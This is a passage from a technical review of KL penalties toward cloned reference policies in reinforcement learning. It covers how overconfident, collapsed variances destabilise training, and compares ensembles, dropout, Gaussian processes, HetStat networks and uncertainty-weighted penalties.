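Their experiments with image classifiers partly agree. On CIFAR10, random priors made little difference to predictions for single images but clearly improved joint predictions for several images. Resampling added nothing when the priors were well tuned, and keeping each example with a probability of only 0.5 made the ensemble worse. They then made some classes noisier than others by mislabeling a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes. The random priors now had almost no effect, while milder resampling, which kept each example with a probability of 0.75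 or 0.9, improved the joint predictions. This helps explain why Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who used small ensembles and judged predictions one at a time, found resampling harmful.

The proof of exactness does not extend to neural networks. The correction that f learns at the training inputs also extrapolates, so f may cancel part of p even away from the data. Osband and colleagues nevertheless found that adding a fixed network worked much better for exploration than penalising each member's distance from its own random weights, although the two methods are equivalent in linear regression. They suggest that penalising a large network's weights gives poor control over its outputs.

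The designer must also choose the scale of the random networks. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried several scales and kept the best for each problem. This requires test data, which an exploring agent does not have for states it has yet to visit. If the scale is too small, the members agree away from the data much as those of an ordinary ensemble would. If it is too large, it can be hard to train f to compensate for the fixed networks, even where there are data.

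## How an overconfident reference policy disrupts training

When a reference policy's variance is close to zero, a KL penalty can produce gradients large enough to make training unstable. Even if the gradients stay manageable, the penalty can keep the agent choosing poor actions in unfamiliar states.

### The objective and the update

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected discounted reward. With a KL penalty toward a reference policy π₀, it maximises

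$$\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and the temperature α sets the strength of the penalty. If π₀ gives every action the same probability, the penalty encourages the agent to act randomly, and the objective is that of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm. If π₀ is cloned from an expert, the penalty encourages the agent to copy the expert in states where π₀ is narrow and to explore in states where it is wide.

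Rudner and colleagues optimise this objective with an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward, less penalties, after taking action a in state s. The actor is the agent's policy. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The critic moves toward the target r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the agent's actions minus α times the KL divergence at s′.
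3. The actor moves to reduce α times the KL divergence minus the average of Q, over states drawn from the replay buffer.

The penalty therefore affects both networks. Because the buffer contains the agent's own experience, the penalty also applies in states absent from the demonstrations.

If the actor could solve the third step exactly in every state, its policy would be

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

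The policy that maximises value minus the penalty is, by the critic's estimate, at least as good as the reference policy. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) gives this guarantee as a reason for using the penalty. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so the maximising policy's value minus its penalty must be at least as high as the reference policy's value. Since the penalty is never negative, the maximising policy's value alone must also be at least that high. However, the guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so in a state where the reference policy is terrible, an agent that is only very slightly better satisfies it.

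### Why the method is used

Cloning alone is often not enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, explains that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead a cloned policy into situations its demonstrations do not cover. The policy may act worse there, which can take it even further from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because the agent practises in the states its own actions lead to.

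Reinforcement learning that starts from a cloned policy often begins by destroying the cloned behaviour. Palenicek and colleagues attribute this "unlearning" to the critic, which starts with random weights. The cloned policy is not optimal for a random critic, so training quickly moves the actor to one that is. A KL penalty limits how far the actor can move while the critic is still unreliable. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) found that cloned policies diverged when finetuned with soft actor-critic's uniform reference. Using the cloned policy as the reference instead reduced the problem.

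The penalty can also greatly reduce the practice an agent needs. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2021) reports a 60% improvement in sample efficiency over soft actor-critic in simulated left turns and roundabouts. Its results were better with an ensemble as the reference policy, so a reference built from neural networks does not always make training fail.

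In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) combined the method with a reward learned from demonstrations to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot-control model. They trained a smaller policy and averaged its actions with pi-0.5's, achieving success rates of at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks. Their method requires a cloned policy that returns to a broad default distribution in unfamiliar states, which ordinary networks do not do.

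### The penalty for two Gaussian policies

Suppose that in some state the agent's action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference policy's has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The KL divergence is the average of log π(a) − log π₀(a) over the agent's actions. Writing out the two Gaussian densities gives

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}-\frac{\mathrm{E}[(a-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[(a-\mu_0)^2]}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

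The agent's actions have an average squared distance of σ² from their own mean, and of σ² + (μ − μ₀)² from the reference mean. Substituting these values gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

As σ₀ shrinks, the logarithm falls slowly while the fraction grows as 1/σ₀², so the divergence goes to infinity. The table shows the divergence when the two means differ by 0.5 and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. The last column gives the gap between the means divided by the reference variance, which determines how strongly the penalty pulls the agent's mean toward the reference mean.

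| Reference variance | Reference standard deviation | KL divergence | Gap ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 128 | 500 |

The agent departs from the reference by the same amount in all three rows. Each divergence is for one action component, and divergences add up over independent components, so a robot hand with 28 independent controls and the same gap in each would have a total divergence of about 3,600 in the last row.

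The penalty also narrows the agent's exploration. For a fixed gap between the means, the divergence is smallest when the agent's standard deviation σ equals the reference's σ₀. Even if the means agree, an agent with variance 0.01 has a divergence of 3.3 from a reference with variance 0.001. The agent can reduce the penalty by varying its actions less, which leaves it with less evidence about whether other actions would be better.

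### Proposition 1 and exploding gradients

To train the actor, the algorithm needs the gradient of its loss with respect to the network's weights φ. It draws random noise ε and writes the action as a function of the noise and the weights, a = f(ε; s). For a Gaussian policy, this is the mean plus ε times the standard deviation. The loss for one sampled action is

$$\alpha\big(\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)-\log\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)-Q(s,a)$$

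The weights affect this loss by changing the action and by changing the probability that the policy gives to it. Proposition 1 of Rudner and colleagues states the resulting gradient:

$$\Big(\alpha\nabla_a\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)-\alpha\nabla_a\log\pi_0(a\mid s)-\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big)\nabla_\phi f(\epsilon;s)+\alpha\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$$

Only the second term in the large brackets contains the reference policy. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a Gaussian reference is −(a − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²). Differentiating it and multiplying by −α gives

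$$-\alpha\nabla_a\log\pi_0(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\frac{a-\mu_0(s)}{\sigma_0^2(s)}$$

This term grows without limit as the reference variance goes to zero, for any fixed, non-zero gap between the action and the reference mean. Halving the reference standard deviation makes the term four times larger. The whole gradient also grows without limit if changing the weights changes the action. Soft actor-critic does not have this problem because its reference policy is uniform, which makes the term zero.

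A small reference variance does not cause an explosion while the agent's policy matches the reference, because the first two terms in the brackets cancel. Palenicek and colleagues start the agent with the cloned policy's weights, so the divergence is initially zero in every state. The problem begins when training moves the agent's policy away from the reference. With a reference variance of 0.001 and α = 1, moving the mean action by only 0.01 produces a pull of 10 back toward the reference.

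The optimiser can reduce this effect. Rudner and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a gradient that is 100 times larger in every state need not produce steps 100 times larger. But Adam does not rescale each state separately. For the same gap, a state with reference variance 0.001 produces a gradient 250 times as large as a state with variance 0.25. A few unfamiliar states can therefore determine most of an update and override what the agent has learned elsewhere.

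The critic's updates become unstable too, because the critic's target includes the divergence at the next state. With α = 1, a divergence of 128 lowers the target by about 128. If the divergence stayed that high at every later step, the penalties would total about 12,800 with a discount factor of 0.99. Rewards of at most 1 per step would total no more than 100, so the critic would mainly predict penalties. Rudner and colleagues confirmed that the critic's gradients also grow as the reference variance shrinks.

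### A steady pull toward poor actions

The second harm can occur even when every number stays finite and training converges. Consider an unfamiliar state where the reference mean is 0 but the best action is 0.5. Let the critic be correct, with Q(a) = −5(a − 0.5)², and let α = 1. Multiplying the reference density by exp(Q) gives a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted average of the two actions:

$$\mu=\frac{10\times0.5+(1/\sigma_0^2)\times 0}{10+1/\sigma_0^2}$$

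Its variance is 1 divided by the same denominator. The optimal policies under this objective are:

| Reference variance | Agent's mean action | Agent's standard deviation | Distance from mean to best action, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 16 |

With a reference variance of 0.25, the agent moves most of the way to the best action and often tries actions close to it, but with a variance of 0.001 it stays almost exactly at the reference mean. The average gradient is zero at both solutions, so a smooth training curve would not reveal the problem. The example also assumes a correct critic, which helps the agent. A real critic learns from the actions the agent has tried, and an agent with the low-variance reference would practically never try 0.5.

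Lowering α is a poor remedy because it weakens the penalty in every state. Palenicek and colleagues point out that it would free the agent from bad actions in unfamiliar states but also encourage it to unlearn the expert's behaviour in familiar ones. The earlier *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) also warns that a poor reference policy can severely restrict what an agent learns under a KL constraint.

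A training method can avoid an exploding KL divergence and still pull the agent towards an overconfident reference policy. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) train robots with help from human operators. They consider the KL divergence hard to optimise because it has no upper limit, so they instead require the agent's action to stay within a fixed multiple of the reference standard deviation from the reference mean. If the multiple is 2, the agent's action can be up to 1 from the mean when the reference variance is 0.25, but only about 0.06 when it is 0.001. This rule works as intended when the variance is small because operators acted consistently, but if the variance has merely collapsed, the rule still confines the agent to the reference policy's mistakes.

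All this assumes the designer wants the agent to explore beyond the demonstrations. If the penalty is meant to stop the agent from doing anything its trusted demonstrators would not do, a reference policy that is broad in new situations is also dangerous, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues.

### Evidence that cloned policies collapse off-data

Rudner and colleagues trained a Gaussian policy network on expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood and tracked its variance at states away from the demonstrations. Across five random seeds, the variance consistently fell as training continued, so the policy became more certain about states for which it had received no new evidence.

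They also plotted the variance across the states of several other tasks and found collapses like the one in the door-opening task. Each plot shows only two dimensions, chosen to capture most of the variation in the states. States in the door task have 39 dimensions, so the plots don't rule out high variance in other directions.

Rudner and colleagues suggest that a network with limited capacity uses that capacity to fit the demonstrations and has none left to represent uncertainty elsewhere. This may be partly right, but limited capacity alone does not explain why the variance should fall, since likelihood training allows it to either rise or fall outside the demonstration data. Their results show that variance tended to fall in the networks and tasks they tested, but do not establish that it does so for all cloned policies.

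Watson and colleagues describe another way for a cloned policy to become overconfident. Many policies draw a value z from a Gaussian and output tanh(z), which keeps the action between −1 and 1. Away from the data, the policy can extrapolate to a mean far from 0, and nearly all actions then fall close to one of the limits. If z has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, most actions lie between −0.96 and 0.96. If the mean is 5, most lie between 0.995 and 1, although the variance of z is the same.

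The penalty grows accordingly. Passing both policies through the same tanh function does not change the KL divergence, so we can calculate it from the two Gaussians for z. An agent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a divergence of 12.5 from the reference with mean 5, the same as in the second row of the first table. Checking only the variance the network outputs would miss this problem.

Overconfidence does the most damage when the reference policy's mean is also wrong. Rudner and colleagues tested cloned policies for the door task on a goal that was not in the demonstrations. The neural network produced a confident but incorrect trajectory, while a Gaussian process produced a more sensible one. This single illustrative case shows that a policy can be both wrong and overconfident, but not how often that happens.

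States with only a few demonstrations can cause similar trouble. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses problems with a finite set of states and actions, where cloning can copy the observed frequencies. If an expert takes a useful action one time in ten in some state, and that state appears in five demonstrations, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them includes the action. The cloned policy then gives it a probability of zero.

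Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, with too few demonstrations, the set of actions a cloned policy can take may exclude every near-optimal policy at least half the time. Their result concerns finetuning on the cloned policy's own attempts at the task, without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty would rule out the excluded actions entirely, because the divergence is infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the reference gives zero probability. In their model, the cloned policy chooses uniformly among actions in any state with no demonstrations, a safe default that an ordinary neural network lacks.

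### Shrinking the variance while keeping the mean fixed

When a cloned policy has both a bad mean and a bad variance, it is unclear which one made training fail. To separate the two, Rudner and colleagues used a reference policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. They kept those means fixed, set a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 across all states, and trained agents on simulated locomotion tasks.

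As the variance decreased, the KL divergence and the average size of the actor's gradients grew sharply. Training became unstable, and the agents' returns either collapsed or improved less. Rudner and colleagues also tried variances below 0.001, but the gradients became too large for the computer's number format. Since the means were identical in every run, the variance must have caused the differences between runs.

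This is good evidence for the mechanism in Proposition 1, but it does not reproduce off-data collapse, because the variance was equally small in familiar and unfamiliar states. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the variance's size, not of how it changes between states. It also does not separate the two harms. Rudner and colleagues describe the means as accurate, but a policy that reaches 60% of optimal performance leaves a lot to improve. A strong penalty would hold an agent near that level even if the penalty's gradients caused no numerical trouble.

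The constant variance also makes the problem easier to fix than it would be in practice. The pull toward the reference mean depends on α/σ₀², so reducing the variance tenfold strengthens it as much as raising α tenfold. Rudner and colleagues kept α fixed for each group of tasks, but a smaller α in the ablation could have restored the original pull in every state, although it would also have weakened the encouragement to keep actions varied. A real cloned policy's variance differs between states, so no single α can restore the pull in all of them.

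In a test closer to normal use, Rudner and colleagues ran an existing actor-critic algorithm on three locomotion tasks, with 15 demonstrations each and either a neural network or a Gaussian process as the reference policy. With the network, the agent learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. They attribute its plateau to copying poor actions in states away from the expert data. This fits the second harm, but the two references differed in their means as well as their variances, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the variance.

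### Instability in the Kitchen tasks

Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024), a separate group, encountered the numerical problem while working on a different method. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, they trained agents to choose among skills, each four time steps long, extracted from recorded behaviour. A learned reference distribution gives the skills that are likely in each state. In an appendix, they compare their usual method, which has no KL penalty, with a version that penalises departures from this distribution.

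The comparison included the Kitchen tasks, where a simulated robot arm must open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch and slide open a cabinet. Wilcoxson and colleagues report that the KL objective was unstable on these tasks because the reference distribution's standard deviation was "quite small" in some states. The penalised version adjusted its temperature automatically, so the instability was not simply the result of a badly chosen fixed α.

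On three maze tasks, the penalised version learned no faster at first and finished with worse performance. Wilcoxson and colleagues tried target divergences from 5 to 50 and initial temperatures from 0.1 to 100, but these changes had little effect. They suggest that the penalty may have kept the policy from improving further. However, the penalised version also lacked the usual bonus for varied actions, which they think made exploration harder, so the maze results cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

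The Kitchen report is brief and gives no measurements of the variance or the gradients. The reference distribution there covers skills rather than individual movements, and it may have been narrow for a good reason, such as consistent behaviour in the recordings. The report therefore supports the claim that a small reference variance can destabilise training, but it does not show whether the variance collapses away from the data.

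## Whether ensembles, dropout or a variance floor cures the problem

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a variance floor all failed in the most direct test, a simulated door-opening task. The reference policies in that test had the same mean actions and differed only in their variances, and the agent learned the task reliably only when the variance came from a Gaussian process. Researchers have since used ensemble variance successfully when learning from demonstrations, but mostly in ways that do not divide by it.

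### The shared-mean test

Rudner and colleagues had 25 demonstrations of the door task, each 200 steps long, and rewarded the agent only for opening the door. They fitted a Gaussian process to the demonstrations, and its mean actions succeeded about 80% of the time. They then kept this mean fixed and combined it with variances from the Gaussian process itself and from neural networks, including a deep ensemble and a network with Monte Carlo dropout.

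The trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance, whereas its success rate with the neural variances never rose above 20% and eventually declined. The means were identical, so the variances must account for the difference. Unlike the constant variances in the earlier experiment, these variances differed from state to state.

The agents trained with neural variances opened the door less than 20% of the time, much worse than the reference policy they were meant to improve on. Rudner and colleagues emphasise that a small variance pulls the agent toward poor actions in states away from the demonstrations. But an agent that copied the reference mean everywhere would have succeeded about 80% of the time, and the exact solution of the penalised objective should do no worse than the reference policy. The low success rate therefore suggests that the updates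 themselves went wrong. The paper reports success rates for this test but not gradients, so it does not show how the updates failed.

The comparison may also favour the Gaussian process somewhat, because the shared mean came from the Gaussian process. Disagreement within an ensemble indicates where the ensemble's own mean is unreliable, and a Gaussian process's mean may be unreliable in different places. Repeating the test with the ensemble's mean would show how much this matters, but the choice of mean seems unlikely to explain a gap of 80 percentage points.

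### Why a floor of 0.01 was not enough

In all these experiments, the likelihood-trained and ensemble policies already had a variance floor of about 0.01. It kept the KL divergence finite, but the agents still failed.

The gradient divides the gap between the agent's action and the reference mean by the reference variance, so a variance floor of 0.01 still allows a pull of 100 times the gap when α = 1. This pull is just as strong in a state the expert never visited as in one where the expert always acted the same way.

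A higher floor weakens the pull toward the reference mean in both unfamiliar and demonstrated states. With the critic from the previous section's example, the agent's mean action moves a fraction 10/(10 + 1/σ₀²) of the way from the reference mean to the action the critic prefers. It should move most of the way in an unfamiliar state, where the reference mean is only an extrapolation, but stay near the expert's action in a demonstrated state early in training, when the critic is still unreliable. The table shows how far it moves.

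| Reference variance | Demonstrated state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 everywhere | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 50% | 50% |
| 1 everywhere | 91% | 91% |
| 0.01 near the data, 1 elsewhere | 9% | 91% |

Only the last row gives the agent what it needs in both states. If a network's variance is below the floor both near the data and away from it, raising the floor only moves the agent from one of the first three rows to the next.

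The penalty can also stay very large even with the floor. When both variances are 0.01, a gap of 0.5 in each of the robot hand's 28 controls gives a divergence of 350 at one time step, while the task's reward is only 0 or 1. If α is near 1, the critic then mostly learns to predict penalties, which could explain why the agents did worse than their reference policy.

### Entropy bonuses, weight decay and heavier tails

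Rudner and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse when training the reference policy. One method adds an entropy bonus to the likelihood, rewarding the policy for spreading its actions. This partly reduced the collapse on the door task, but the variance was still high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere. The variance also became more irregular, with isolated "islands" of high variance away from the data.

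The formula for the bonus suggests why it helps so little. For a Gaussian policy, the entropy is log σ plus a constant. If the squared errors at a demonstrated state average v, training with a bonus of weight β maximises

$$-(1-\beta)\log\sigma-\frac{v}{2\sigma^2}$$

The best variance is therefore v/(1 − β). With β = 0.01, the largest weight in their plots, this is only about 1% above the variance without a bonus. The bonus, like the likelihood, applies only at demonstrated states.

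Weight decay did not correct the pattern either, and when it was strong, the network no longer fitted the variance of the demonstrations. An ensemble of likelihood-trained policies did slightly better, because its variance collapsed in only some regions away from the demonstrations. An agent that explores is likely to enter some of those regions, so this improvement may not be enough.

The remaining variant replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which gives more probability to actions far from the mean. Its density at an action a falls as exp(−|a − μ₀|/b), where μ₀ is the mean and b sets the width, so its pull on the agent is α/b at any distance. With α = 1 and a distance of 0.5, a Laplace distribution with b = 0.1 gives a pull of 10, while a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 50. If both widths shrink to 0.01, the pulls become 100 and 5,000. The Laplace policy is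 therefore less prone to exploding gradients, but its width also shrank far from the demonstrations. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the agent performed slightly better than soft actor-critic, which uses no demonstrations. It learned nothing useful on the door task or on another in which the hand rotates a pen.

### Limits of the evidence

The shared-mean test covers one task, and each experiment used six random seeds. The gap between 20% and nearly 100% is probably too large to be chance, but six runs of one task can't show how often neural variances fail in general.

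Rudner and colleagues plot the variance but report no calibration score, so their result shows that a variance with the Gaussian process's shape can make training succeed, but not how accurate that variance has to be. The Gaussian process might have had poor coverage away from the data and still worked, because the penalty mainly needed to be weak there.

Variance estimates from neural networks worked much better on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, agents outperformed the best earlier methods whether the reference policy was a deep ensemble, a dropout network or a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process gave the highest return, but the other two were competitive. The ensemble had 15 members and the dropout network had a drop rate of 0.1, both chosen by searching over a few settings.

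With only one demonstration, the Gaussian process did as well as with 15, while the ensemble and dropout fell further behind. This fits the idea that neural variances cause problems mainly where demonstrations are missing. Running repeats similar movements, so 15 demonstrations may cover most of the states a good runner visits. But the reference policies in this comparison also had different means, so the variance may not explain the whole gap.

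### The Gaussian process and what it costs

Rudner and colleagues gave their Gaussian process a squared exponential kernel for the locomotion tasks and a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, for the robot hand. In their main door experiment, the agent reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many.

The extra computation depends on the number of demonstrated steps. The table gives the time in seconds for one epoch of 1,000 training batches.

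| Demonstrated steps | HalfCheetah, network | HalfCheetah, Gaussian process | Door, network | Door, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| 5,000 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| 15,000 | 12.0 | 46.5 | – | – |

Rudner and colleagues call the increase modest, which is fair for the door task's 5,000 steps but less so for 15,000, where an epoch takes almost four times as long. The time to evaluate the policy's probability grows with the square of the number of steps, so extrapolating from the last row gives roughly 26 minutes per epoch for 100,000 steps on the same hardware. Faster approximate methods exist, but a kernel also needs a useful measure of distance between states, which is hard to define for camera images. Rudner and colleagues list image inputs as a case that needs better models.

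### Networks whose variance returns to a preset level

A neural network's variance can also return to a preset level away from its training data, as a Gaussian process's does, if its last layer has the right form. Watson and colleagues introduced such networks, called HetStat policies, because their imitation method derives a reward from the cloned policy. The reward for an action is α times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the cloned policy and its probability under a broad prior. In demonstrated states, the reward should be positive for the expert's actions and negative for others. In unfamiliar states it should be zero, which requires the cloned policy to match the prior. If the policy stayed narrow there, the reward would instead favor actions that copy its extrapolations.

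A HetStat policy computes the action before the tanh function as z = **w**ᵀφ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and the weights **w** have a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The variance of z is then

$$\phi(s)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(s)$$

The features are sines and cosines of many random combinations of the network's earlier outputs. Since sin² + cos² = 1, the feature vector φ(s) has the same length for every state, which we can scale to 1. If every weight starts with variance λ, z has variance λ at every state. The inner product of two states' feature vectors, ρ, is 1 when the states are the same and close to 0 when they are far apart, because the terms in the sum then have mixed signs and nearly cancel.

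Suppose that fitting one demonstrated state reduces the variance of the weights along that state's features from λ to 0.01λ and leaves all other directions unchanged. The variance at another state is then

$$\lambda\,(1-0.99\,\rho^2)$$

The variance is 0.01λ at the demonstrated state and returns to λ where ρ is close to 0, much as in a Gaussian process, though the match is only approximate with a finite number of features. The calculation takes no longer when there are more demonstrations. Distance is measured between the outputs of the network's earlier layers, not between the states themselves, so if those layers map an unfamiliar state to nearly the same outputs as a demonstrated one, the variance will be small there too.

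Palenicek and colleagues used HetStat policies as reference policies in XQCfD and tested them on 11 manipulation tasks with success-only rewards, using ten random seeds and usually 200 demonstrations per task. Replacing the HetStat policy with a standard network made training clearly worse on 6 of the 11 tasks. On one task, in which a robot arm moves a can into a bin, the HetStat policy also lowered the condition number of the actor's loss (the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest curvature) about a hundredfold. A high condition number makes gradient descent slow or unstable.

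These results support the finding that the reference policy's behaviour off-data matters, and they show that a neural network can behave as required. They also limit the finding, because a standard network did about as well on the other five tasks. XQCfD has several protections that the door experiment lacked. The agent starts as an exact copy of the reference policy, half of each training batch comes from demonstrations, and the cloned policy uses the faithful loss. The KL penalty was also less useful on some tasks, since removing it caused complete unlearning on only six. Where cloning had a low success rate, the agent could learn from the demonstrations in its training batches without the penalty.

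The comparison does not isolate the effect of the variance, because changing the last layer also changes how the mean extrapolates. It also did not include reference policies with ensemble or dropout variances, so it doesn't show whether such policies would have worked on the six tasks where a standard network did badly.

### Ensemble variance as added noise

Wagenmaker and colleagues use ensemble variance without a KL penalty. Their method, posterior behavioural cloning, widens the cloned policy before finetuning so that the agent tries actions the expert might have taken but the demonstrations omit.

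The simplest way to widen a policy is to choose a random action some fixed fraction of the time. Like a variance floor, this adds the same spread in every state. For problems with finitely many states and actions, their Proposition 3 shows that this is inefficient. The random actions do harm in states where the demonstrations already establish what to do, so the more demonstrations there are, the less noise the policy can add while still performing as well as ordinary cloning.

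The proposition measures the benefit by coverage. A policy has coverage γ if it gives every action at least γ times the probability the demonstrator gives it. The lower γ is, the more attempts finetuning needs to find the demonstrator's actions. In the worst case, the coverage from uniform noise that preserves the cloned policy's performance shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of demonstrations.

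Theorem 1 shows that noise based on uncertainty avoids this loss. It mixes the cloned policy with a posterior policy, which gives each action the probability

$$\frac{\text{times the expert took the action}+1}{\text{visits to the state}+\text{number of actions}}$$

With ten possible actions, an action the expert never took gets a probability of 1/15, or 6.7%, in a state visited five times, and about 0.1% in a state visited 1,000 times. Adding uniform noise 10% of the time would give it 1% in both states. The mixture performs as well as ordinary cloning up to a constant factor. For actions that are not already very common, its coverage is about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. This coverage does not shrink as 1/T as the number of demonstrations, T, grows.

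Robots have continuous actions, so Wagenmaker and colleagues approximate the posterior with an ensemble:

1. Resample the demonstrations with replacement and train one network on each resampled dataset to predict the expert's action.
2. At each demonstrated state, compute the covariance of the networks' predictions.
3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the expert's action whenever it appears in training.
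4. Train the final policy, a diffusion model that can represent complicated distributions of actions, on the noisy actions.

They compared this with ordinary cloning and with adding the same amount of noise in every state. In one set of tests, they ran each policy 1,000 times and used the results to train a value function. At test time they sampled several actions from the policy and chose the one with the highest estimated value, a method called Best-of-N. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

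| Task | Ordinary cloning | Constant noise | Ensemble noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Move a can | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Fit a square nut | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Average of 16 Libero tasks | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 |

Ensemble noise was best on every row except the can task, where constant noise led by about one standard error. After 2,000 runs, ensemble noise was slightly ahead on that task, by 84.5 to 82.4. On the 16 Libero tasks, which involve camera images and language instructions, constant noise produced 10 of the 22 percentage points gained over ordinary cloning, so a large part of the benefit came from the extra variation itself and the rest from adding it in the right states. Before finetuning, ensemble noise did not reduce success on these tasks, while constant noise lowered it slightly, from 22.2% to 20.9%.

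The extra spread helped mainly by giving the value function more actions to choose from. On the block task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the 2,000 training runs and another to supply actions at test time. Success was 82.7% when ordinary cloning collected the data and the widened policy supplied the actions, but 29.4% with the roles reversed. The method also worked on a real robot arm. After 100 practice runs, the arm put a toy corn cob in a pot in 13 of 20 attempts with ensemble noise and 5 of 20 with ordinary cloning.

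### Weighting a language model's penalty by its certainty

KL penalties are also common when finetuning language models, which generate text one token at a time. The reference policy is then usually the model before finetuning, and its uncertainty appears in the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, propose multiplying the penalty at each token by

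$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}$$

where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, H_max is its largest possible value, and β controls how strongly certainty matters. If there are 16 possible characters and the model considers two equally likely, the fraction is 0.75. With β = 10, the penalty falls to about 6% of its usual size. If the model is almost certain of one character, the penalty hardly changes.

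The test used a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained on eight digits with reinforcement learning. The model tended to fail at a few "critical tokens", where it had to process an extra digit and a mistake ruined the answer. The weighted penalty led to much higher accuracy than the standard penalty, under which the probability of the correct character at these points often fell back to its starting value.

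The method worked because the model was less certain at the tokens where it needed to change. Its certainty was on average 0.33 lower there than at other tokens for a model pretrained on up to three digits, and 0.13 lower for one pretrained on up to seven. If a reference model is confidently wrong, the weight stays close to 1 and the penalty still discourages the agent from correcting the mistake. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight does not account for uncertainty about the model itself or address overconfidence. The method makes better use of uncertainty already present in the model's predictions, but it does not repair variance collapse.

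### Why ensembles can fail in one use and help in another

Ensemble variance failed on the door task but improved finetuning in posterior behavioural cloning. No experiment has swapped the two uses while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation given here is inferred from how the methods work.

A KL penalty needs the ensemble's variance in every state the agent visits, including those far from the demonstrations, where the members may extrapolate in the same way. Posterior behavioural cloning computes the variance only at demonstrated states. Resampling is more informative there because, if a state has few similar examples, leaving some out can change the prediction considerably.

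The consequences of an underestimate also depend on how the variance is used. Suppose the variance should be 0.04 but the ensemble gives 0.0004. In a KL penalty, this makes the pull toward the reference mean 100 times too strong. When the variance sets the size of added noise, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2. The result is close to ordinary cloning, so the agent loses the benefit of the method but is otherwise no worse off.

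Other successful methods also limit the damage from a wrong variance. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, use an ensemble of critics to decide how strongly to imitate each demonstrated action. If the critics' average value for that action exceeds the average for the agent's own action by Δ, and the two estimates have variances σ_d² and σ², one version of their method gives imitation a weight of

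$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

With Δ = 1 and both variances equal to 1, the weight is 0.76. If the variances are 100 times too small, the weight rises to almost 1. It cannot exceed 1, even though the formula divides by the standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues report gains across eight robotics tasks, including a success rate of 0.920 on block stacking, compared with 0.064 for an existing method.

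*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses a reward of +1 when its five networks agree and −1 when they disagree, so mistaken agreement can change the reward by at most 2 at each step. The networks train for a fixed 2,000 epochs on resampled data, which is meant to make them fit the demonstrations but extrapolate differently elsewhere.

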